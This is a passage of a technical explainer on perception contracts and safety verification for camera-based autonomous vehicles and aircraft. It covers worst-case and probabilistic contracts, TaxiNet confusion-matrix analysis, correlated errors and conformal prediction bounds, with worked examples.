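
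The bound r is convenient, but it rules out many estimates that M\* permits. At 20 m/s, if the car has not started braking, its estimate matters only when the obstacle is at least 25 and less than 27 meters away, where it must be at most 30 meters. Farther away, any estimate is safe, even 200 meters for an obstacle at 60. The car checks every 2 meters, so exactly one check falls within this range on each approach. If the car isn't braking by then, safety depends on that one image, so a tester should collect many images from that range.

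Underestimates are always safe because they only make the car brake earlier. A perception component that always reports 0 meters satisfies the safety contract, but the car never gets anywhere. Miao and colleagues, who correct perception errors during driving, exclude the "always brake" solution with a softer requirement that the correction interfere as little as possible, and note that interference has no obvious measure. In the braking example, a second requirement can limit underestimates to q meters. With q = 10, a car at 20 m/s starts braking at most 40 meters from the obstacle and stops at most 15 meters short of it. The complete contract is then:

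M(x) = {x̂ : x − q ≤ x̂ ≤ x + 5 − 0.1v}

If the road is clear, perception must not report any distance at or below the trigger.

These numbers also depend on the brakes. If the deceleration may be as low as 7.5 m/s² while the controller still assumes 8, the car needs 26.7 meters to stop from 20 m/s, and the permitted overestimate falls from 3 meters to 1.3. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 meters to stop and crashes even with perfect perception.

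### Letting safety set the size of the error

An engineer can derive a contract by hand when it involves only one distance and one threshold. Steering in a lane depends on both the car's offset from the lane center and its heading, so the sets of harmless errors have more complicated shapes. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), a forerunner of perception contracts, Hsieh, Li and colleagues used a solver to find these sets. They simulated a small electric vehicle in a lane 4 meters wide. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, estimated offset and heading, and a standard controller steered the vehicle.

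Hsieh and colleagues divided the offsets up to 1.2 meters and the headings up to 15 degrees into a grid. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to LaneNet's estimates on labeled images to capture any systematic bias. They then used a solver to search for the estimate that would break the invariant and was closest to the fitted value. The set M(s) is a ball around the fitted value with a radius just below that distance. The computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell on average. A program checker then confirmed that the controller's C code preserved the invariant with M in place of perception.

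This M is correct by construction, but LaneNet's conformance to it must be measured. On the finest grid, which had 160 cells, more than 90 percent of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the ball in several cells. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as the probability that the system is safe, because their test images were spread evenly over positions and headings, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the center of the lane.

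### An invariant that is too tight

Conformance was worst near the lane center, where the car is safest. The cause was the invariant. It required that V, a combined measure of offset d and heading error ψ, never increase from one step to the next:

V = √(d² + ψ²)

A perfectly centered car has V = 0, so the slightest steering error increases V. The permitted error therefore shrinks to almost nothing near the center. Hsieh and colleagues replaced this invariant with V ≤ 1.27, and the failures at the center disappeared. The remaining failures were real and occurred where the car was near the edge of the lane and pointed outward.

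Astorga and colleagues, who studied the same vehicle, relaxed the requirement in a different way:

V(s′) ≤ max(V(s), ρ)

V may now grow, but not beyond ρ. The states were divided into 40 regions. With ρ = 0, every training image led to a harmless estimate in 22 of them. With ρ = 1, this was true in 30, for the same network and images. Before retraining a network that violates its contract, it is worth checking whether safety requires the invariant. In the braking example, a requirement to stop at least 3 meters short of the obstacle reduces the tolerance to 2 − 0.1v, which is zero at 20 m/s.

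A looser invariant must still exclude every unsafe state, and any mistake in how the engineer defined those states carries over into the contract. Hsieh and colleagues measure lane departure at the middle of the front axle, so a wheel can cross the line while the car still counts as safe.

### A learner and a solver

A ball is a poor fit when errors in one direction are harmless and errors in the other are not. Astorga and colleagues therefore wrote contracts as decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. Each rule compares a sum or difference of the true and estimated values with a constant. Their tool starts from pairs of a true state and the network's estimate that preserve the invariant, and then repeats two steps:

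1. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs and rejects all the harmful pairs found so far.
2. A solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the harmful examples. If there is none, the tree is a correct contract.

One contract from the lane-keeping study applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 meters left of center and points slightly back toward it. Let a be the error in the offset, in meters, and b the error in the heading, in radians. Positive errors make the car steer left, away from the center. The main branch accepts an estimate if a + b < 0.163 and b < 0.132. A second branch accepts some estimates with a combined error of up to 0.415. The main branch sets no lower limit on either error, much as the safety contract for braking permits every underestimate.

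For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 labeled images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With ρ = 1 and speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, their tool found a contract in all 40 regions when the trees could refer to all four true and estimated values. In the 30 regions without harmful training images, finding a contract took 321 seconds on average and up to 141 rounds. The same kind of tree also worked in all 25 regions for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Other settings did worse, and the tool found a contract in about 85 percent of regions across the lane-keeping experiments. In a direct comparison, computing the balls used by Hsieh and colleagues took about 5 seconds per region, while Astorga and colleagues' tool took about 95. However, in regions with some harmful images, the balls covered only half of the harmless estimates on average.

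To test the contracts on new data, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts correctly classified 99.9 percent of the new estimates as harmless or harmful in regions without harmful training images, and 88.6 percent in the other regions. This shows that a tree learned from one set of images carries over to others from the same simulator, though real roads would be a harder test.

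The proofs also have a gap. Rounding errors and approximations of trigonometric functions sometimes caused the solver to return false counterexamples. When all the counterexamples it returned were false, the researchers accepted the contract but acknowledged that they had not strictly proved it. An engineer who relies on such a contract should confirm it with a second tool.

Testing against a contract can expose errors that testing the whole system misses. In one simulated scene, LaneNet detected two lanes where there were three, and the car kept its heading instead of steering right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. A low-speed test drive would therefore pass, even though the estimate violates the contract, which requires the estimate to be harmless at every speed in the model.

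### Shrinking the environment until a contract exists

Astorga and colleagues fix the range of scene conditions in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues treat it as something to be found. Their algorithm, DaRePC, starts from a wide range E and a nominal condition in which the system is known to work. It proceeds as follows:

1. Sample states and conditions, run perception on them, and fit a contract M. Each M(s) is a ball just large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
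2. Compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach with M in place of perception.
3. If this set meets the requirement at all times, return M and E.
4. If the set lies entirely outside the requirement at some time, return the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove conditions from E in which the estimates are far from the truth, and begin again.

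Li, Yang and colleagues prove that DaRePC always finishes if the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin, and if M approaches the network's actual behavior as E shrinks to the nominal condition.

One test of DaRePC used a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft descends at 3 degrees from 2.3 kilometers away and has to stay within a series of boxes that get smaller toward the runway. The conditions were combinations of ambient light brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and sun angle, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. After 12 rounds, DaRePC had a contract and a reduced set of conditions. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as one might expect. It also removed some conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network. Some darker conditions at the same sun angles remained,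 because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. An engineer who set separate limits for light and sun angle would probably have missed both effects.

The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions and violated it in 8 of 10 under the removed conditions. When Li, Yang and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 4 meters to 40 and of starting distances from 10 meters to 30, DaRePC returned a counterexample instead of a contract. All 30 simulations from that counterexample failed.

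The weak point is conformance, because the safety proof requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but the target for the landing system was only 90 percent. In the 30 successful landings, about 400 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover those landings. One of them left the computed set of reachable states, although it still met the safety requirement. A second test, with a racing drone in varying fog and light, used a target of 70 percent because the drone's perception was so sensitive. All 20 simulated flights under the conditions DaRePC kept succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. The evidence that DaRePC separates good conditions from bad is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the good ones are always safe.

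The reduced E is an operational design domain derived from the safety requirement. It covers only the two quantities the simulator varied, and someone still has to keep the aircraft out of the excluded conditions.

### Contracts for stability

An invariant keeps the aircraft within limits but doesn't require it to get closer to the planned path. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function V, a measure of deviation that has to keep falling until the system reaches a target set. Conformance stays the same. If F(s, ŝ) is the rate at which the state changes when the controller acts on ŝ, correctness becomes:

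∇V(s) · F(s, ŝ) ≤ −W(s), for every s outside the target set and every ŝ in M(s)

The left side is the rate of change of V, and W(s) is a positive number. The target is a set instead of a single point because, close to the planned path, the perception error is larger than the deviation the controller is supposed to correct. Lane keeping needed a relaxed invariant for the same reason.

In the landing example, V is half the squared position error plus a term for the orientation. The target set is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error within 3.6 meters. The algorithm divides the states into small cells and computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each. It then removes scene conditions until the bound is low enough everywhere outside the target set. Li, Ji and colleagues found contracts for the landing simulator and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying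 light and snow.

A landing contract should state how fast the aircraft has to converge, because stability alone sets no deadline and so does not guarantee a good landing. Li, Ji and colleagues use W = 0.001 outside the target set. At 10 m/s, the 2.3-kilometer approach takes 230 seconds, and over that time this condition guarantees a decrease in V of only 0.23. A position error of 10 meters corresponds to V = 50. The aircraft may well converge much faster than the condition guarantees.

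### The weakest assumption on perception

All of these methods fit the contract to a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the contract without using the network. It models the controller and the physical system as a finite set of states and transitions, and allows any perception output at any time. Its algorithm works backward from the unsafe states, marking every state from which perception could no longer prevent a failure. The sequences of true states and estimates that avoid all marked states form the weakest assumption. A perception component makes the modeled system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. The assumption corresponds to M\*, extended from single estimates to whole sequences.

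In one example, an aircraft follows the center line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. With offset and heading each divided into three intervals, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and an assumption about the estimates had 7 states. With 101 intervals for the offset, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

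The method also uses the full assumption to derive rules for single images. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 meters off to one side and turned more than 11.66 degrees in a certain direction, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. Perception may report the offset as centered or the heading as straight, but not both. The controller responds to all three estimates with the same turn. Developers can use such a rule as a requirement before training anything, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner does so.

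The guarantee covers only the simplified model. That model divides the offset into three intervals, so the modeled aircraft moves sideways by a whole interval, about 5 meters, in a single step. An engineer would need a finer grid and evidence that the model includes everything the real aircraft can do. A finer grid has more states, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of states.

### When no contract fits the data

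Suppose tests of the braking car at 20 m/s show overestimates of up to 4 meters, but the contract permits only 3. Making M larger would restore conformance but break correctness, and discarding the bad images would only hide the problem. The engineer can retrain the network, exclude the conditions that caused the errors, or change the rest of the system. Raising the trigger's margin from 5 meters to 6 makes the car brake a meter earlier, which increases the tolerance at 20 m/s to 4 meters. Limiting the speed to 10 m/s also gives a tolerance of 4 meters, which is enough if the errors are no larger at the shorter distances that matter at that speed.

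Lin and colleagues make this redesign systematic by running their analysis for many controller settings and keeping the best one, for example the one with the largest set of safe states. *VISION-SLS* (2026) takes the perception error as given and plans the path and the controller together. In one test, it steered through an area where perception was more accurate. On a small-scale driving task with laser distance readings, it was safe in 100 percent of cases, against 93 percent reported for an earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid, so conformance remains an open question here too.

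A tool can also return a correct contract that the network violates. In 10 of the 40 lane-keeping regions, some training images led to harmful estimates even with the relaxed invariant. In some of these regions, the car was near the edge and turned away from the lane, and LaneNet often failed. Astorga and colleagues still obtained a contract for each region by using only the images that led to harmless estimates. Such a contract describes what perception would have to achieve in the region, but the network violates it on the excluded images.

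### When the image does not determine the state

Some contracts are impossible for any network to satisfy. If two true states s₁ and s₂ can produce the same image, a component that receives only this image has to give the same estimate for both. It therefore satisfies the contract only if that estimate is in both M(s₁) and M(s₂).

For example, a wide trailer 50 meters away and a trailer half its size 25 meters away can look the same to a single camera if nothing else in the scene reveals the scale. At 20 m/s, perception can still meet the safety contract alone by reporting 25 meters in both cases, though the vehicle will make some needless stops. With the second requirement and q = 10, the permitted estimates are 15 to 28 meters for the near trailer and 40 to 53 meters for the far one. These ranges do not overlap, so training cannot produce an estimate that is acceptable in both cases. The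 engineer has to add a sensor, use several images, tolerate more needless stops, or exclude such obstacles from the stated environment.

The racing drone combines each new image with earlier ones, so its estimate depends on how it reached its current position, but M(s) depends only on the current state. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore collected their samples along the planned flight path. Their evidence for conformance applies to flights close to that path, and a drone that reaches the same position by another route may produce estimates outside the contract.

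## Writing the contract as probabilities: the confusion matrix and the Markov chain

A single bad estimate violates a worst-case perception contract, and the safety proof then no longer applies. This happened even in the simulated landings that met the requirement. A violation also does not show whether the system will fail once in ten runs or once in ten million. Mitra and colleagues write that guarantees without probabilities may be too strict for realistic settings.

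A probabilistic contract limits how often perception may report each estimate. It uses these probabilities:

q(ŝ | s) = the probability that perception reports ŝ when the true state is s

The randomness comes from the scene conditions e. A worst-case contract specifies only which of these probabilities must be zero. It is the better choice if a network can meet it, because it holds no matter how often each condition occurs. The probabilistic version is for networks that sometimes output a harmful estimate, in systems whose safety requirement allows a small probability of failure.

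*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the weakest-assumptions example. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system, and other researchers have verified it with generated images. The limits are again 8 meters and 35 degrees.

### Counting right and wrong estimates

The first step is to divide the aircraft's position and heading into intervals. An aircraft within 1.6 meters of the line counts as centered, one between 1.6 and 4.8 meters away as left or right, and one between 4.8 and 8 meters away as far left or far right. A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the line counts as straight, and anything beyond that as left or right. This gives 15 combinations of position and heading, plus error states for an aircraft that exceeds a limit.

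Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on all of them and counted how often each true interval led to each reported interval. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix, and developers routinely make one to evaluate a classifier. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives an estimate of q. For the heading, the counts and probabilities are:

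| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) |

For the position, the probabilities are:

| True position | Images | Far left | Left | Center | Right | Far right |
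|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Center | 4,084 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

Overall, TaxiNet identified the correct position interval for 62.4 percent of the images and the correct heading interval for 70.0 percent. The rows of the confusion matrix are more informative, because they show that TaxiNet recognized 96 percent of left headings but only 52 percent of right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position on the aircraft may explain the difference.

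### Adding the controller and the aircraft

The controller chooses one of three actions from the reported intervals:

| Reported position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Center | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft model is equally simple. If the aircraft is heading straight, a turn points it to one side and moves it one interval in that direction. If it is pointing to one side, going straight moves it one more interval that way, turning back straightens it, and turning further exceeds the heading limit.

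Together, these parts form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of all estimates that make the controller choose an action leading there:

P(s, s′) = Σ q(ŝ | s), summed over every ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′

Let p_k(s) be the probability of reaching an error state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is an error state. For any other state, p_0(s) = 0 and

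p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p_{k−1}(s′), summed over every s′

A probabilistic model checker is a program that solves such equations for large chains. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM to compute the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of exceeding the heading limit. The size of the chain depends on the number of intervals, not the number of weights in the network, so the method works for networks too large for any tool to analyze directly.

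### Two control steps by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts centered and straight, so the correct action is to go straight. The controller turns right if TaxiNet reports a centered aircraft heading left, or an aircraft on the left whose heading is straight or left. Adding up the cases for each action gives:

- turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266
- turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121
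- go straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614

The aircraft therefore makes a needless turn in about 39 percent of first steps. One turn cannot break the heading limit, but a second turn in the same direction does.

After a right turn, the aircraft is on the right and heading right. The probability of another right turn comes from the rows for those intervals:

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368

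After a left turn, the aircraft is on the left and heading left. Another left turn requires TaxiNet to report a right heading, which it never did for these images, or to report the position as right and the heading as straight. The probability is 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.00004. The heading limit is therefore broken within two steps with probability

0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 = 0.0098

The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. Nearly all of the risk of leaving comes from one sequence, in which the aircraft turns right and then goes straight twice when it should turn back. This sequence has probability 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091.

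About one run in a hundred breaks the heading limit within two steps, which is far too often for an aircraft. But the model is nearly as coarse as the one behind the weakest assumptions, so the comparison between left and right is more useful than the exact rate. Almost all the risk is on the right, where TaxiNet performs worst, and the overall accuracy of 70.0 percent does not show this.

The calculation also works backward, from a limit on the system to a limit on perception. To keep the two-step heading risk below 0.001 without changing the first step, the probability of a second right turn must be below 0.001 / 0.266 = 0.0038, about a tenth of its current value. This is a probabilistic perception contract for one state, and a developer can test a new version of TaxiNet against it. Mitra and colleagues describe a general version of this method that uses Pacti, the tool for calculating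 with contracts. The user gives a minimum probability that the system meets its requirement, and Pacti returns a perception contract as a confusion matrix.

### A guard that rejects doubtful images

The system can also reject images that TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to learn rules about the values of TaxiNet's neurons. Each rule describes a pattern that occurred in that set only when the estimate was off by more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. During operation, if an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it enters a fail-safe state, for instance by handing control to the pilot.

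Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 percent passed this guard. On those images, accuracy rose to 65.8 percent for position and 76 percent for heading. The guard also more than halved the rate at which TaxiNet reported a right heading as left, from 0.107 to 0.048. With the new probabilities, the hand calculation gives a two-step heading risk of 0.0043 instead of 0.0098.

The model also underestimates how often the guard will reject ten images in a row and stop the aircraft. It gives each new image an independent 17.9 percent chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the ten images come from almost the same place at almost the same time, so if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

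### How far to trust the estimated probabilities

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but by the same 3/n rule as for error-free test sets, the probability of this error could still be as high as 0.14 percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure with a tool called FACT, which treats the matrix entries as unknowns, derives a formula for the failure probability, and finds the lowest and highest values that the counts allow. This takes much more computation than calculating with fixed numbers. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for the guarded system with a horizon setting of N = 30, while FACT could not get beyond N = 4 within two hours. Since the model counts from 1, N = 4 covers only three moves of the aircraft. Even to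 reach N = 4, they had to leave out every transition that did not occur in the data, although a check at N = 3 suggested that this made little difference.

Later work avoids the formula by using an interval Markov decision process, which gives the model checker a range for each probability and lets it choose the worst value at every step. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also corrects for changes in the detection rate within a distance bin. A detector may find an obstacle more reliably at 41 meters than at 49, but a single entry for 40 to 50 meters hides this. The paper fits a smooth curve to the detection rate and widens each probability range by the amount the curve changes within the bin. Its guarantee assumes that the true rate changes no more than the curve does.

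They tested the method on an emergency brake in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car started 50 meters from an obstacle at 20 meters per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Models with a single estimate for each probability never predicted a range that contained the true safety probability, whatever the width of the distance intervals. The corrected models' ranges always contained it, but became wide when the distance intervals were large. The 181,000 labeled images came from only 500 drives, and images from the same drive are not independent, so the confidence intervals are probably narrower than they should be.

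The width of the intervals can decide the result. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and checks whether its intervals still hold in a new environment. In a simulated task of reaching a waypoint, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with square cells 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with cells half as wide. A poor result may therefore come from the grid, so it is worth trying a finer one before concluding that the network is the problem.

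### A fixed mix of conditions

The TaxiNet analysis assumes that the images for each state are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The images for each state must have the same mix of light and weather as in operation, but the number of images per state can differ, because the counts in each row of the confusion matrix are divided by that row's total.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 percent on the bright images and 53.87 percent on the dark ones. They built a separate matrix for each group and computed the probability of breaking either limit within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centered and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. The worst-case probability was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551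 in the dark. It was 0.307 with one matrix for all images, which amounts to choosing the lighting at random again at every step.

The accuracies imply that about 57 percent of the images are dark. If that share of runs were entirely in the dark and the rest in bright light, about 33 percent of runs would fail, which is close to the pooled figure. So the pooled matrix gives a reasonable average for this mix, but it overstates the failure rate tenfold for an airport that uses the system only in bright light and greatly understates it for runs in the dark.

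Watson and colleagues also proved a bound on the probability of failure when the light changes in an unknown order. They divide a run into blocks of 20 steps and look for a set of distributions over the aircraft's state. If a block starts from any distribution in the set, it must fail with probability at most ε, and if it does not fail, the state at its end must again follow a distribution in the set. A run of k blocks then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. In constant bright light, ε = 0.01 works for TaxiNet, so ten blocks fail with probability at most 0.096. If any block may be dark, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound for ten blocks is 0.97, which is too high to be useful.

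Splitting the data helps only with conditions that someone thought to separate. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu answers the objection that a dataset may be unrepresentative by saying that the system should be safe "at least in this average case". That is a fair defense of the method as a minimum test. A high failure probability on the available images is a good reason to reject a design, but a low one supports the design only under the conditions in which the images were taken.

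### Position and heading errors that occur together

The hand calculation multiplies a position probability by a heading probability, which is correct only if the two errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed independence to keep the model simple, but both estimates come from the same image, so a shadow across the center line could easily distort both.

The effect can be large. For an aircraft on the right and heading right, a second right turn happens mainly when TaxiNet reports the position as center (probability 0.339) and the heading as left (probability 0.107). The probability of both errors together is 0 if they never coincide and 0.107 if every heading error comes with a position error. The same reasoning applies to the first step, so even if every entry in the two tables is correct, the two-step heading risk could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.034. The value for independent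 errors is 0.0098.

Watson and colleagues solve this problem by counting pairs, with one row for each combination of position and heading. Their matrix for dark images shows a pattern that separate tables would obscure. When the aircraft was centered and straight, TaxiNet classified it correctly 499 times but as centered and heading left 621 times. In bright light, the counts were 964 and 44. A matrix of pairs has 15 rows instead of 8, so each row has fewer images and its estimates are less certain.

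### Errors that last for many images

The chain also assumes that each image has an independent chance of error. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused an error in one is usually still there in the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) predicts that overestimates of distance will be positively correlated between adjacent images. It calls for developers to show that the system is safe under such a correlation unless they have strong reasons to rule it out.

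Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10 percent of images, and the car crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in any given five consecutive images is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose instead that the probability of a miss is 0.9 after a miss and 1/90 after a detection. The detector still misses 10 percent of images in the long run, so its confusion matrix is the same. But the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066, more than 6,000 times as high.

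Lasting errors do not always increase the risk. If a single miss were enough to cause a crash, the detector with independent errors would be more dangerous, because its probability of at least one miss over 20 images is 0.88, compared with 0.27 for the detector whose misses come in clusters. Assuming independence is too optimistic when the system can recover from isolated errors but not from a series of them. Unfortunately, people usually choose a probabilistic contract because the system can recover from isolated errors.

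In the two-step TaxiNet calculation, suppose that a smear on the lens makes TaxiNet report a left heading throughout 10.7 percent of runs, and that TaxiNet reports a right heading as left only in those runs. Both tables stay the same. In a run with the smear, the aircraft turns right at the first step with probability 0.852 and again at the second with probability 0.340. The two-step heading risk is then about 0.107 × 0.852 × 0.340 = 0.031, three times the result for independent errors.

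Simulated driving supports the concern. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) fed artificial missed detections into Apollo, an open-source driving system, and controlled the share of time without detection separately from the average length of each gap. When the car followed another vehicle toward a red light, raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the detector always saw them but often treated them as a new object, so Apollo could not estimate their speed and did not brake. A contract for such a system has to cover the continuity of tracking as well as missed detections.

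A Markov chain can represent lasting errors if its state also records whether the previous estimate was wrong. The developer then needs labeled video to count how often one error follows another, because separate images do not show this. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses such a chain to model missed detections when designing a cruise controller. It assumes that the rates of losing and regaining an object are known in advance, but notes that they may vary with weather, traffic and light.

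The newer verification methods only partly relax this assumption. Watson and colleagues keep the light constant for 20 steps, but within that time each estimate still depends only on the light and the current state. The ranges used by Cleaveland and colleagues and by Peper and colleagues can account for a slight dependence between images, but not for a miss rate that jumps from 10 to 90 percent after the first miss.

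An engineer can also put the limit on sequences directly into the contract. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, starts from hazards that need several errors in a row. For example, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. The safety case needs a formula that bounds the probability of such a sequence in terms of errors in single images, and the formula may vary with driving conditions. SMIRK's requirement on runs of five images is a simpler rule of this kind. A tester can check it on recorded drives without assuming anything about how errors in successive images depend on each other.

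## Bounding perception error over a whole run with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction treats a whole run, such as one landing or one approach to an obstacle, as a single data point. It uses recorded runs to calculate a limit that the perception error will stay within throughout a new run, with a chosen probability. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume how errors in successive images depend on each other, as they would with a confusion matrix, which counts single images.

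### From recorded runs to a bound

The engineer records N calibration runs, in which a precise reference system measures the true state s_t at every step t. Each run gets a score R, which is its largest error:

R = max d(ŝ_t, s_t), over all steps t of the run

Let α be the permitted probability that a new run exceeds the bound. The engineer chooses α before looking at the scores, sorts them, and takes the k-th smallest as the bound, where

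k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and α = 0.05, k is 200 · 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest score.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. The new run's score brings the total to 200. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. It stays within the bound if it is among the 190 smallest, which has probability 190/200 = 0.95. Ties can only increase this probability. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, and it still holds if a smear on the lens spoils every image in a run.

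If the closed loop tolerates errors of up to 3 meters, as the braking car does at 20 m/s, a bound of 2.6 meters meets the requirement but 3.4 meters does not. If the tolerance r(s) varies with the state, the engineer can use the largest value of d(ŝ_t, s_t)/r(s_t) over the run as the score and check that the bound is at most 1.

### What the 95 percent covers

As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the 95 percent is the probability that a new run stays within the bound, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Once the engineer has collected one set, the bound is fixed, and the share of future runs that stay within it may be higher or lower than 95 percent.

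*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that, for independent runs without ties, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k, which here are 190 and 10. In nine out of ten calibration sets, the share is between about 92 and 97 percent. In 46 percent of sets, it is below 95 percent.

A safety case should not rely on a probability that close to one half. If the engineer uses the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th, the probability that fewer than 95 percent of future runs stay within the bound drops to 2.7 percent. Collecting more runs also helps, since *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with more runs, the share of future runs within the bound concentrates near or above its target.

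The guarantee is also an average over all runs and does not apply to each road or state separately. It can hold even if perception fails in every run on wet roads at dusk, as long as such runs are rare. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual condition without assumptions about the distribution. An engineer who needs a 95 percent guarantee on wet roads at dusk has to collect a separate calibration set for those conditions.

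### One bound per step or one per run

An engineer could also calculate a separate bound for each time step. If a run has 100 steps and each bound holds with probability 95 percent, the error may exceed five of the bounds in an average run, and could exceed at least one in every run. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation in a run is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. The engineer can therefore cover the whole run with probability at least 95 percent by setting α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 at each step.

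Such a small α requires many runs. If k is greater than N, there is no k-th smallest score and so no finite bound, which means N must be at least 1/α − 1. The separate bounds therefore need at least 1,999 runs, while scoring each run by its largest error needs only 19. With 19 runs, the bound is the largest score, and the probability that it covers fewer than 95 percent of future runs is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent. It takes 59 runs to bring this probability below 5 percent.

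When a run is scored by its largest error, the worst moment sets the bound for the whole run. If errors reach 3 meters at long range but only 0.3 meters at short range, the bound is about 3 meters everywhere. In 2024, Matthew Cleaveland, Insup Lee and others published a remedy that multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. They choose the weights on a separate set of runs. The bound for each step is then the bound on the weighted maximum divided by that step's weight. This works well if all runs reach the difficult part at about the same time.

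### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the state space into M regions. In each region, the score of a run is its largest error while it is there. Region i gets its own share αᵢ of the permitted probability and its own bound ηᵢ:

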